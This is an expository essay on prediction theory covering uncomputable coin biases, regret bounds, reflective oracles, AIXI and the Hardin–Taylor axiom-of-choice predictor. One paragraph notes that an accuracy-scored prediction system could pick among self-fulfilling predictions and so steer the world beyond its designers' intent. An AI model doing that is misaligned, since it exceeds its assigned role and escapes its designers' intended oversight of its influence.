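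### A coin with an uncomputable bias

The coin's *bias*, its probability of landing heads, might be an uncomputable number. Suppose the lamp is lit whenever the coin lands heads, and the *n*th binary digit of the coin's bias is 1 if program *n* halts on input *n* and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example, programs 1 and 3 halted and program 2 did not, so the bias starts 0.101 in binary and lies between 0.625 and 0.75.

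No computable measure describes this coin exactly. Such a measure would give the bias as the probability that the lamp is lit at step one. A program could then compute the bias to any precision and determine from it which programs halt, which no program can do.

The tosses do reveal those answers, but very slowly. Ord and Kieu calculate that after 2^(*j*+2*k*−2) tosses, the share of heads is within 2^(−*k*) of the bias, with at most a 2^(−*j*) chance of error. Getting within 1/1,024 with less than a 1% chance of error takes 2²⁵ tosses, about 34 million. That is roughly enough for ten binary digits, and each further digit takes four times as many tosses. *Effective Aspects of Bernoulli Randomness* (2019) reports a theorem of Kjos-Hanssen that a program can compute the bias from any endless series of tosses that is random for that bias.

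### What Laplace's rule loses

Predicting the lamp well doesn't require knowing many of these digits. Laplace's rule gives "lit" a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* lit steps out of *n*. It did badly against a sequence built to contradict its predictions, but it does well here.

For the history lit, lit, dark, lit, the rule's probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5, and their product is 1/20. For any history of *n* steps, the denominators multiply to (*n* + 1)! and the numerators to *k*!(*n* − *k*)!, so the rule gives the whole history the probability

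*k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gets the same formula by averaging over all possible biases with equal weight. If *C* = *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) is the number of ways to arrange *k* lit steps among *n*, the formula is 1/((*n* + 1)*C*). In the example, *C* is 4, so the probability is 1/(5 × 4).

Now consider a rival that knows the bias. It gives the same probability to all *C* histories with *k* lit steps. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so each is at most 1/*C*. The rival's probability for the actual history is therefore at most *n* + 1 times that of Laplace's rule, and the regret of Laplace's rule is at most

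log₂(*n* + 1) bits.

The proof never uses the value of the bias, so the limit is the same whether or not the bias is computable, and it applies to every history. The limit is about 10 bits after 1,000 tosses, or 0.01 bits per toss, and about 20 bits after a million, or 0.00002 bits per toss.

The regret per toss approaches zero because the rule's estimate of the bias improves. After *n* tosses the error is typically proportional to 1/√*n*, and the extra loss from a slightly wrong probability is proportional to the square of the error. For our coin, the next toss adds about 0.72/*n* bits of regret on average. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the total regret does too, by about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles.

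Laplace's rule loses the full log₂(*n* + 1) bits only if the lamp is always lit or always dark. A slightly different rule, due to Krichevsky and Trofimov, uses (*k* + 1/2)/(*n* + 1) and loses only 5.8 bits on a lamp lit 1,000 times in a row. *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information* (2021) gives the lowest worst-case regret any predictor can achieve as ½ log₂ *n*, plus smaller terms, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule achieves it. The worst-case regret of Laplace's rule also grows logarithmically, but with a larger constant factor.

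### Nearby biases, nearby predictions

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes that an uncomputable bias should not be a major problem, because there are computable numbers as close to it as we like. Two coins with nearly equal biases give nearly equal predictions at every step. This kind of approximation didn't help with lookup tables, because tables that matched the record could still disagree completely about the next step.

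Suppose the true bias is about 0.685 and a model uses 0.68. The table compares its average regret with that of Laplace's rule.

| Tosses | Fixed bias of 0.68 | Laplace's rule, average | Laplace's rule, limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 bits | 4.0 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.8 bits | 5.7 bits | 13.3 bits |
| 100,000 | 8 bits | 7.4 bits | 16.6 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 83 bits | 9.0 bits | 19.9 bits |

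The fixed model is better for tens of thousands of tosses, but its regret grows in proportion to the number of tosses. In a 2018 proof, Dobrev rounds all probabilities to hundredths and says that the difference will be noticeable only after a very large number of steps. For this coin, the difference reaches 1 bit after about 12,000 tosses.

Solomonoff's mixture also predicts well when the coin's bias is uncomputable. It includes Laplace's rule, so if that rule has a program of 100 bits, the mixture's regret relative to the true bias is at most 110 bits after 1,000 tosses and 120 bits after a million. If the bias is computable, the mixture also includes a predictor that uses exactly that bias, so its regret never exceeds a fixed number of bits.

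If the coin's bias is uncomputable, no computable predictor can keep its regret below such a fixed limit. V'yugin (2008) proved in *On empirical meaning of sets of algorithmically random and non-random sequences* that a program using fair coin tosses has probability zero of printing a sequence that is random for a given uncomputable bias. If a computable predictor's regret stayed below 10 bits on those sequences, it would have to give them at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the biased coin gives them. The biased coin gives them probability 1, so the predictor would give them a positive probability, which contradicts the theorem.

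Giving up computable methods would recover very little of this loss. The statistician Hodges found that one can sometimes estimate a coin's bias better than by using the share of heads. One chooses a value, such as 1/2, and switches to it whenever the share of heads is close enough. If the bias is exactly 1/2, the estimate eventually becomes exact. Vovk (2008), in *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability*, proved that a computable method can get this advantage only at computable biases. An uncomputable method could also get it at our halting coin's bias, but even an uncomputable method can get it at only countably many biases, which excludes almost all of them.

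V'yugin concludes that a coin with an uncomputable bias specified in advance has no empirical meaning, because no combination of chance and computation would produce its tosses. Uncomputable biases can still arise by chance. A program can choose the binary digits of a bias by tossing a fair coin, and make tosses with that bias, generating more digits as it needs them. The bias will almost surely be uncomputable. But the whole procedure is a program with a fair coin, so its output follows a computable measure, the one given by Laplace's rule. Whether we call such a world computable therefore depends on whether we treat its bias as a fixed law or as one more result of chance.

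### Probabilities that keep changing

An uncomputable bias does little harm because it is the same at every toss and its later digits hardly matter. Changing the 20th binary digit changes the probability of "lit" by about one in a million.

A lamp whose probability changes at every step can be much harder to predict. Suppose that at step *n* the lamp is lit with probability 3/4 if the *n*th binary digit of Chaitin's constant is 1, and with probability 1/4 if it is 0, so that every digit matters as much as the first. A predictor that knew the digits would lose 0.81 bits per step on average. The lamp's history matches the digits except that about a quarter of them are reversed at random. Since the digits are algorithmically random, the history almost surely is too, and computable predictors can't do better than 1 bit per step in the long run. Their regret therefore grows by at least 0.19 bits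 per step on average, or about 190,000 bits over a million steps.

Laplace's rule will settle on a probability of 1/2, which matches the average but is wrong at every step. A computable stand-in would have to follow the changing probabilities closely, which would mean predicting the digits. The modeller would never find evidence of a problem, because the lamp passes every test for a fair coin that a program can run. The loss appears only when the modeller's predictions are compared with those of someone who can look up the digits.

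Changing probabilities need not cause this much regret. If the lamp's bias changes only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a predictor can restart Laplace's rule at each of those steps. Its regret over the first million steps is then less than 200 bits, even if all 20 biases are uncomputable. Dobrev suggests simulating unpredictable chance with a distribution that changes at random from time to time. A program that tosses a coin can do this, so the result is again a computable measure.

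When the agent can't work out a probability, such as the chance that a boss will agree to a pay rise, Dobrev lets the model give a range. A range from 1/4 to 3/4 would be correct for the lamp that follows Chaitin's constant, but it wouldn't determine which odds a predictor should give at any particular step.

*On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) notes that a predictor's probabilities cannot in general converge to the true ones if we know nothing about the process. Predictors do exist for the class of all *stationary* processes, in which the probability of a pattern does not depend on when we start watching. This class includes coins with uncomputable biases. But an agent that explores can't rely on stationarity, because its actions change and the world's responses depend on them. Even if the chess opponent never changes its program or its coin, its replies will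 change when the agent tries a new opening.

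## A world that contains other reasoners

The chess opponent in the last section follows a fixed program and coin flips. A better opponent would study the agent's past games and adjust its play, so the agent's world would contain something that models the agent.

*Matching pennies* is about the simplest game in which two players try to predict each other. In each round, Ann and Ben choose heads or tails without seeing each other's choice. Ann wins a point if the choices match, and Ben wins one if they differ. Ann knows the rules, so she only has to learn how Ben chooses, which depends on what he expects her to choose.

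If Ann and Ben had each other's programs, each might try to run the other's. Ann's program would run Ben's, which would run Ann's, and so on, so neither would ever choose. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) compare this to *The Princess Bride*, in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by guessing what Westley will think Vizzini thinks about him.

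### A class without its own best reasoner

Suppose Ann and Ben learn from experience instead. Each has a list of deterministic strategies that the other might be using, gives every strategy on it a positive weight, and updates the weights after each round. To keep things simple, each cares only about winning the current round.

If Ben's strategy is on Ann's list, her regret relative to it is limited. Her predictions therefore become correct and nearly certain, and from some round on she always wins. Likewise, if Ann's strategy is on Ben's list, he always wins from some round on. They can't both always win, so at least one player's strategy is missing from the other's list.

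Longer lists don't help, because a player whose list gains the missing strategy may reply differently, and the new replies may be missing from the opponent's list. If both lists contain every computable deterministic strategy, at least one player must be using an uncomputable strategy. No list can contain every strategy, since there are uncountably many. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe this as typical of reasoners that learn by updating weights, which usually have to be more powerful than the world they learn about.

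Some small classes do contain their own best replies. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the game repeats forever and each player's list contains only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. One strategy on the list has no fixed round and defects only in response. The best reply, which is also on the list, is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first.

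However, Leike and colleagues note that the class no longer contains the best reply if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player who might be facing tit-for-tat can have a reason to try cooperating again after a defection, which the original strategies never do.

### What a grain of truth guarantees

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved what happens when the players' lists are good enough. Their players repeat a game forever and see every move. Each knows their own payoffs, has separate beliefs about each of the other players, and plays a best reply to those beliefs. The beliefs must also contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Wyeth and colleagues restate the theorem with only a weaker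 condition, that a player never gives probability zero to something that has a positive probability of happening.

The grain can be very small, since any positive starting weight limits a mixture's regret.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by doing so. Kalai and Lehrer conclude that for every ε above zero, there is almost surely a time after which the players behave almost exactly as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players don't have to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

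The theorem doesn't provide any beliefs that meet the condition. Finding a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class became known as the *grain of truth problem*. Proofs by John Nachbar and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that several natural versions of the problem have no solution. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years for anyone to find a non-trivial class.

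### When an opponent makes a world uncomputable

Dobrev's second reason for going beyond computable functions was that the world may contain other agents. In *Language for Description of Worlds*, Dobrev writes that an uncomputable agent would make the world uncomputable, which is right provided the agent's actions affect what we observe. Elsewhere in the paper, Dobrev writes that agents will make the world uncomputable, without saying that the agents must be uncomputable themselves. That is wrong, as Dobrev (2012) had already shown in *The Definition of AI in Terms of Multi Agent Systems*. If one program calculates how the world responds to everybody's actions, and others calculate what the other agents do, we can join them into a single program for the world as one agent finds it. If the programs toss coins, the joined program gives a computable measure.

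The later paper accepts this for chess, since a program can run the two-player world if it includes a chess-playing program. The agent's difficulty is that it doesn't know which chess-playing program that is. An October 2020 version by Dobrev calls a world with a second agent non-deterministic because nobody knows exactly how that agent will behave. But the first agent could know just as little about an opponent whose program was ten lines long.

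Dobrev has a better argument for describing other agents as agents, which is that it makes the description simpler. In his noughts-and-crosses world, an O appears on the board whenever the agent places an X. A description without an opponent has to include the whole rule for where the O's appear, but it is easier to suppose that somebody who wants to win is placing them. Similarly, a sunbather might suppose that a god of suntan moves the clouds, and bring it gifts. Dobrev says it doesn't matter whether the god exists, only whether the gifts lead to more sunny days.

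He also argues that we can assume the other agents are computable, because we have only finitely many values, from birth to the present. As we saw with lookup tables, this assumption doesn't help Ann predict Ben's next choice, which he may be making by predicting hers.

The proof that we can join the programs assumes that each one always produces an action. Ann's and Ben's programs break this assumption when each tries to run the other. An ideal reasoner may have no such program, and AIXI is the standard example.

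AIXI weighs possible worlds the way Levin's mixture weighs predictors. It then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, where later rewards count for less so that the total stays finite.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, worked out how far from computable this is. Planning is much easier if the agent already knows its world. The table compares agents with an infinite future:

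| Planner | Nearly best actions | Exactly best actions |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable world | computable | limit-computable |
| AIXI, original formula for value | not limit-computable | not limit-computable |
| AIXI, step-by-step formula | limit-computable but not computable | uncomputable, but limit-computable for a program that can consult the halting lamp |

The lower limits for AIXI hold for particular choices of universal machine. AIXI is harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictor for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and it is hard to detect the tie, even though AIXI could take either action. Second, the original formula counts only futures in which observations never stop, which causes the same difficulty as removing all the programs that stop printing from Solomonoff's mixture. Leike and Hutter avoid the first problem by accepting an action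 within ε of the best, and the second by calculating values one step at a time. They argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary program could approach it.

The earlier argument applies to two reasoners with AIXI's list of worlds if they know they are playing matching pennies and care only about the current round. At least one of them chooses uncomputably and is therefore missing from the other's list. So Dobrev's claim does hold for some opponents, namely reasoners that themselves assume a computable world.

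### An oracle that may toss a coin

Giving both players the halting lamp would only move the problem up a level, as it does in Putnam's argument. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a different kind of help, the *reflective oracle*.

A question to the oracle specifies a program, a history and a fraction *p*, and asks whether the program outputs 1 after that history with a probability above *p*. The program may toss coins. It may also consult the same oracle, even about itself. Leike and colleagues give the rules for answering:

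- If the probability of a 1 is above *p*, the oracle must answer yes.
- If the probability of a 0 is above 1 − *p*, the oracle must answer no.
- Otherwise, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probabilities.

Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, so that answer would be wrong too. The oracle can avoid the contradiction by tossing a fair coin, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the rules allow any answer. A biased coin would not work, because the program's probability of outputting 1 would then be above or below 1/2,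 and the oracle would have to give a definite answer.

The rules also cover programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle can treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5, as long as it does so consistently. To find this number, we ask the oracle about *p* = 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow it to within about 1/1,000, without our having to wait for the program to finish.

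So every program, including those that run forever, gives a complete set of predictions. We saw that no program can list all computable predictors without also listing programs that fail to answer. But a program can list all the predictors that use a given reflective oracle. Their mixture is also a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class it mixes.

Putnam's argument doesn't rule this out, even though another program can use the oracle to check whether the mixture gives 1 a probability above 1/2 and then output the less likely symbol. Suppose this program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in the mixture. Whenever the oracle's answer is certain, so is the program's output, and the mixture loses more than one bit on it. The limit on regret allows fewer than 100 such steps on average. At all other steps the mixture must give 1 a probability of exactly 1/2 and the oracle answers at random,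 so the program's output is a coin toss, which the mixture predicts as well as any predictor can.

### Agents inside their own class

An agent also has to choose actions. With the oracle, it can calculate the value of each action to any precision, but this won't show whether two values are exactly equal. Leike and colleagues scale values to lie between 0 and 1 and write a program that outputs 1 with probability

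(*V*(heads) − *V*(tails) + 1)/2,

where *V* is the value of an action. They then ask the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.6, the probability is 0.55 and the answer is yes, so the agent chooses heads. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is equally good. The agent always makes a best choice, and its strategy is itself a program with the oracle.

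Now suppose that Ann and Ben know each other's programs and both choose this way, still caring only about the current round. If Ben leaned towards heads, Ann would always choose heads, and Ben would then always choose tails. With the only consistent answers, both choose heads with probability 1/2, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Leike and colleagues prove that for any game that a program with the oracle can run, the class contains strategies that are all best replies to one another.

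*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, states the result for agents that have to learn. An agent that averages over the whole class and acts on the result is itself in the class. Its prior therefore has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true world positive probability, even when that world contains other agents just as powerful.

The first proof that reflective oracles exist didn't show how to find one. Leike and colleagues show that at least one is limit-computable. At stage *k*, a program gives trial answers to the first *k* questions, using only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps and rejects the trial answers if they break the rules. It then tries to extend the answers to stage *k* + 1 and goes back if no extension works. Each stage has finitely many possibilities, so the program goes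 back to any stage only finitely often, and the answers converge.

With such an oracle, the class contains every computable measure and lies within the limit-computable ones. The oracle's power is limited, though. A program can't, in general, use a reflective oracle to solve the halting problem, because the randomness in its answers obscures too much information.

### What the players learn

Leike and colleagues said that convergence to equilibrium in known repeated games followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues found that this needed more work, so they constructed the class of strategies explicitly and proved that players who predict one another using a mixture over it meet the theorem's condition. If Ann and Ben care very little about later rounds, they will eventually choose heads about half the time.

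Nachbar's impossibility theorem does not apply to the class because some of its strategies are essentially random. The theorem assumes that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability. The oracle makes it possible to write a random strategy for which the class contains no such deterministic strategy.

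Foster and Young's theorem concerns matching pennies with payoffs changed by small random real numbers. Heads and tails then almost surely never have exactly the same value to a player, so rational players never randomise, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow payoffs to be arbitrary real numbers. Assuming computability makes a difference here, since a payoff chosen at random from an interval is almost surely uncomputable.

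If the players don't know what game they are in, even a grain of truth may not be enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Ben always chooses heads. Ann wins two thirds of the rounds, and would win them all if she always chose heads. Both players start out nearly certain that any change of strategy would lead to zero reward forever, so they never risk a change and never learn that this is false.

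*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The agent picks one possible world at random, according to its current weights, acts as if that world were real for a while, and then picks again. It therefore tries things that a strictly rational agent would consider too dangerous. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game, known or not, the probability that each such player is within ε of a best reply approaches 1. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to players with more than two actions, and both papers show that the strategies can be limit-computable. However, the players don't always act on their best estimate, and they may never learn how the others would respond in situations that don't arise. In a world where some mistakes can't be undone, trying everything could also be fatal, and a player close to the best reply would then be doing only about as well as anyone could after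 such a mistake.

Every player also has to use the same oracle, which is a strong assumption. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle can consistently answer yes, answer no, or choose between them with a fair coin flip. If Ann's oracle always answers yes and Ben's always answers no, the same program outputs 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, and Ann's class may not include an opponent who uses Ben's oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify, and suggest that the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

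*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) is about a practical form of the same ambiguity, in systems built only to answer questions. If people act on a prediction, several predictions might each come true if announced. A system scored on its accuracy could then choose among them, and so influence the world even though its designers meant it only to predict.

### Agents that predict themselves

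So far, each agent has predicted the others and chosen its own actions. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent also predicts its own actions. Its beliefs are about whole universes that include those actions. The agent gives every universe in a countable class a weight and updates the weights on both what it does and what it sees. The resulting mixture contains a *self-model*, which predicts the agent's next action, and an *environment model*, which predicts what it will observe after that action.

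Suppose Ann gives equal weight to two possible universes. In the first, Ben is a copy of her who always makes the same choice. In the second, Ben chooses by tossing a fair coin. After ten rounds in which their choices match, the first universe has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so Ann's next choice is strong evidence about Ben's. An agent that treated its actions as coming from outside the world would have no natural way to express this.

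But the agent's class of universes needs to include the agent itself, which is the grain of truth problem again. Wyeth and colleagues solve this part of the problem for a related design called Self-AIXI, which considers each possible next action and uses its self-model to predict what it will do afterwards, rather than planning those later actions. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's strategy belonged to the class in its self-model, without giving an example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the strategies that use a reflective oracle form such a class. The argument that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as a full planner also needs a technical condition about actions the agent doesn't take, and nobody has shown that any pair of classes meets it.

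### Learning part of a world

An agent may be able to learn the rules of a game even if its opponent is too powerful to predict. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies this kind of partial knowledge in sequences that the agent only watches. Suppose every even-numbered symbol repeats the one before it, and the odd-numbered symbols could come from anywhere, including an uncomputable source. There may not be a computable measure that describes the whole sequence, so the usual convergence guarantee doesn't apply. Kusum reports a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that Levin's version of Solomonoff's mixture can fail to learn this pattern, although Solomonoff's rescaled version learns it.

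A reflective oracle allows a short proof that the mixture learns the pattern. We construct a rival that predicts a repeat at every even step and copies the mixture's predictions at every odd step. The rival is a program that uses the oracle, so it belongs to the class, and the mixture's regret relative to it is limited. The two lose the same amount at odd steps, and the rival loses nothing at even steps. If the rival has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, the mixture loses at most 50 bits over all the even steps together, wherever the odd symbols come from. This proof wouldn't work for a mixture of computable predictors, because a rival that copied the mixture would be uncomputable and so outside the class.

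Kusum extends the method to models that give only a range for each probability, as Dobrev's models sometimes do. If the true probabilities always lie within the range, the mixture's predictions almost surely approach that range. For the lamp that follows the digits of Chaitin's constant, the predictions are therefore eventually between 1/4 and 3/4 or very close to that range, but a constant prediction of 1/2 would also meet this condition.

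## Predicting in continuous time with the axiom of choice

A program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, and the halting lamp, though uncomputable, can be defined in one sentence. Suppose we count any function from records to predictions as a method, even if nobody could calculate, approximate or describe it. Some method then comes surprisingly close to always succeeding if time is continuous, though none always succeeds when time comes in steps, because every method has an opposing sequence.

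Suppose the lamp is lit or dark at every moment, where the moments are real numbers. Bajpai and Velleman (2015), in *Anonymity in Predicting the Future*, imagine a separate agent at each moment who knows the lamp's state at all earlier moments and has to guess its current state. In 2008 Christopher Hardin and Alan Taylor proved that there is a rule with which all but countably many of these agents guess correctly, whatever the lamp does.

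Countably many moments take up no time in total. If we number the errors, we can cover error 1 with an interval of a millionth of a second, error 2 with an interval half as long, and so on, and the intervals add up to two millionths of a second. The first interval can be as short as we like, so the total can be too. A moment picked at random from an hour therefore has probability zero of being an error.

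Predicting the present value from earlier ones is easy for something that changes continuously, such as a temperature. Cox and Elpers (2022), in *How robustly can you predict the future?*, point out that one can guess the value that the earlier readings approach. But Hardin and Taylor's theorem also covers a lamp that flickers without a pattern. No rule can be right about all such lamps at every moment, because whatever the rule predicts for noon, some lamp with the same past does the opposite.

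### Putting every scenario in order

A *scenario* specifies the lamp's state at every moment, past and future. The rule depends on putting all scenarios in a special kind of order.

A *well-ordering* arranges a set so that every non-empty subset has a first member. The positive whole numbers are well-ordered by size, but the positive fractions are not, because there is no smallest one. A well-ordering can't contain an endless sequence of earlier and earlier members, because those members would form a subset with no first member.

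The *axiom of choice* states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for the picks. We can use such a function to pick a scenario to go first, then another from those that remain, and so on, continuing after infinitely many picks until none are left. The result is a well-ordering of the scenarios. Nearly all mathematicians accept the axiom, although it has some strange consequences.

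Hardin and Taylor's rule is to find the first scenario in the ordering that fits the past, and guess whatever it specifies for the present. Suppose the ordering begins like this:

1. always dark
2. always lit
3. dark before noon, lit from noon on
4. lit from noon until just before one o'clock, dark at all other times

If scenario 4 is the true one, the rule makes two errors.

| Time | First scenario that fits the past | Guess | Lamp |
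|---|---|---|---|
| before noon | 1 | dark | dark |
| noon | 1 | dark | lit |
| between noon and one | 3 | lit | lit |
| one o'clock | 3 | lit | dark |
| after one | 4 | dark | dark |

### Why the errors are countable

Suppose the rule errs at two moments, *s* and a later moment *t*. Any scenario that fits the past at *t* also fits the past at *s*, so the scenario used at *s* cannot come after the one used at *t* in the ordering. The two scenarios also differ, because only the one used at *t* is right about *s*. The scenario used at *s* therefore comes earlier.

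If there were an endless series of errors, each at an earlier time than the one before, the scenarios guessed at those times would come earlier and earlier in the ordering. A well-ordering doesn't allow this, so the error times are also well-ordered. Every error except the last, if there is one, therefore has a next error. For each error that has a next one, we can pick a different fraction between the two times. There are only countably many fractions, so there are only countably many errors.

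Infinitely many errors may occur just before a moment, for example at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 of a second and so on, but not just after one, as they would at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on.

### When time comes in steps

*Proving Induction* (Paseau, 2011) states the theorem for any kind of time whose moments form a line. The set of times at which the rule errs is always well-ordered. But if time consists of steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, the set of all steps is also well-ordered, so the rule can be wrong at every step.

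We can check this with a lamp that always does the opposite of what the rule predicts. Each observation eliminates the scenario the rule has just used, so the rule moves to a later one. This can continue forever, because a well-ordering only rules out moving to earlier scenarios forever. The proof therefore doesn't exclude this lamp.

The rule resembles identification by enumeration, which also uses the first hypothesis that fits. In both cases, each error eliminates at least one hypothesis that comes before the true one. If the true hypothesis is number 500 on a numbered list, there can be at most 499 errors. But there are uncountably many behaviour functions, and in any ordering of them, most come after infinitely many others.

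An opponent has more trouble in continuous time, because they must settle the lamp's whole past before they can contradict the rule at any moment. They can contradict it at every moment in a well-ordered set by taking those moments in order and keeping the lamp dark at all other times. But they can't take all the moments of an hour in order, because no moment has a next one. The same method works against any other rule at any well-ordered set of moments, so no rule could have a better guarantee than Hardin and Taylor's.

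It follows that the rule may fail every time anyone uses it. If an observer consults it once a second, the times of consultation are well-ordered, and Paseau notes that the rule could be wrong at all of them. Predicting one second ahead at every moment doesn't help. Half a second after a wrong prediction, the observer still hasn't seen the predicted moment, so the rule may go on using the same wrong scenario.

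### Infinitely many observations

*Justifying Induction Mathematically* (Paseau, 2008) mentions an extension of the theorem in which the observer needs to know only some interval just before the present. However, any interval, no matter how short, contains infinitely many moments, more than the number of observations any agent in the earlier sections makes in an endless life.

Pruss (2015) gives an example in which an infinite past is useful even without the axiom of choice. At every coin toss, infinitely many tosses have already happened and only finitely many are still to come. The guesser says heads if infinitely many past tosses were heads, and tails otherwise. Every guess is the same, because finitely many tosses can't change whether there are infinitely many heads. If there are infinitely many heads, the guesser is right on all of them. If not, there must be infinitely many tails, and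 the guesser is right on all of those. So the guesser is certain to be right infinitely often. With the axiom of choice, the guesser can do better and make only finitely many mistakes.

Pruss's rule fits in one sentence, but applying it requires knowing whether there have been infinitely many heads, which nobody can tell from a finite record. In *Unfortunately, the Universal Predictor Cannot Be Made Constructive*, Urenda, Kosheleva and Kreinovich consider an observer who has finitely many readings and wants to predict the next one exactly. If the next reading could be any real number, the prediction is correct for only one of them, so any predictor is wrong for almost all continuations, even if it can choose which future moment to predict.

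The title attributes this to the need for a constructive predictor, one that somebody could carry out. But the proof applies to every function from finite records to predictions, computable or not, so having only a finite record is enough to rule out success. Urenda and colleagues also note that prediction becomes possible if the observer can assume that the function belongs to a limited family. For example, three exact readings determine a parabola, just as a finite record can determine a machine with a known number of states.

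The observer in Hardin and Taylor's theorem may also need a reliable clock. Bajpai and Velleman prove that some rule still errs only countably often if the observer doesn't know what time it is or how fast time is passing. But if guesses must also stay the same however time is smoothly stretched and squeezed, they construct a scenario, with many possible states instead of two, in which the past looks the same at every moment. The observer then always makes the same guess, and since each state occurs only countably often, that guess is right only countably often.

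### Random moments and random futures

Until the lamp in the table lit up at noon, its past was identical to that of a lamp that would stay dark. The rule must make the same guess for both, so it is wrong about one of them. *Does the Hardin–Taylor Predictor Actually Predict the Future?* (Yurtsever, 2026) uses a similar pair to show that when the rule errs depends on the complete scenario. An observer at noon cannot tell whether the rule's guess for noon is wrong.

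Yurtsever considers a stronger kind of success, in which the chosen scenario stays correct for some time after the present. The rule achieves this too at all but countably many moments. Suppose we use it to predict a speck of dust that moves at random in water. There are two ways to ask how likely it is to succeed:

- Fix the speck's whole path, past and future, and pick a moment at random. The rule succeeds with probability 1.
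- Fix a moment and the path up to then, and let the speck continue at random. The rule has chosen one exact continuation, and the speck has probability zero of following it for any length of time, so the rule fails with probability 1.

Both answers are correct, but someone who has to make a forecast now has fixed the moment and is waiting for a random future. Yurtsever concludes that the theorem limits how often the rule needs correcting but does not guarantee that any particular forecast will be correct.

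This rule's overall success rate is 1 or 0, depending on whether we average over moments first or over paths first. Normally both orders would give the same rate. They can differ here only because the rule is not *measurable*, which means roughly that we cannot assign consistent probabilities to its successes and failures.

*Getting rich quick with the Axiom of Choice* (Vovk, 2016) shows how the same feature affects trading. A trader buys and sells something whose price changes continuously, and may borrow money and bet on a fall. Given a well-ordering of all possible price paths, the trader can start with one dollar, never risk bankruptcy, and have infinitely many dollars as soon as the price has moved at all. In the version of probability theory Vovk uses, an event counts as practically impossible if a trader could get infinitely rich whenever it happened. Any change in the price would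 then count as practically impossible. The theory avoids this by allowing only measurable strategies, a restriction it usually doesn't need when trading happens in steps.

### A proof of induction?

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody could prove that the past is a guide to the future. In *A Proof of Induction?* (2007), the philosopher Alexander George presented Hardin and Taylor's theorem as a reason to reconsider Hume's confidence.

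George distinguished two claims we might want to justify: that some strategy reliably predicts the future from the past, and that our own ways of extrapolating are reliable. George thought the theorem established only the first. The axiom of choice supplies an ordering of scenarios but gives no preference to simple or familiar ones. After a lifetime of green emeralds, the first scenario in the ordering that fits the past may be one in which the next emerald is red.

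Paseau replied in 2008 that the theorem doesn't even provide a strategy, only a function. A strategy must be something one could state, and standard set theory cannot define a well-ordering of the real numbers. A definable ordering of scenarios would yield one, so nobody can state the ordering that the rule needs. Paseau compares this to a president who has occupied another country and has no plan for leaving. An adviser argues that an exit plan exists, because a plan is a series of sentences and every series of sentences exists in the abstract, but this would not satisfy the United Nations.

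This objection depends on which axioms we accept. Paseau acknowledges that we could define the ordering in a stronger set theory. One candidate adds the axiom of constructibility, which limits sets to those built up in a definable way, but mathematicians don't generally accept this axiom. Even with a defined ordering, the observer would still need infinitely many observations to use the rule.

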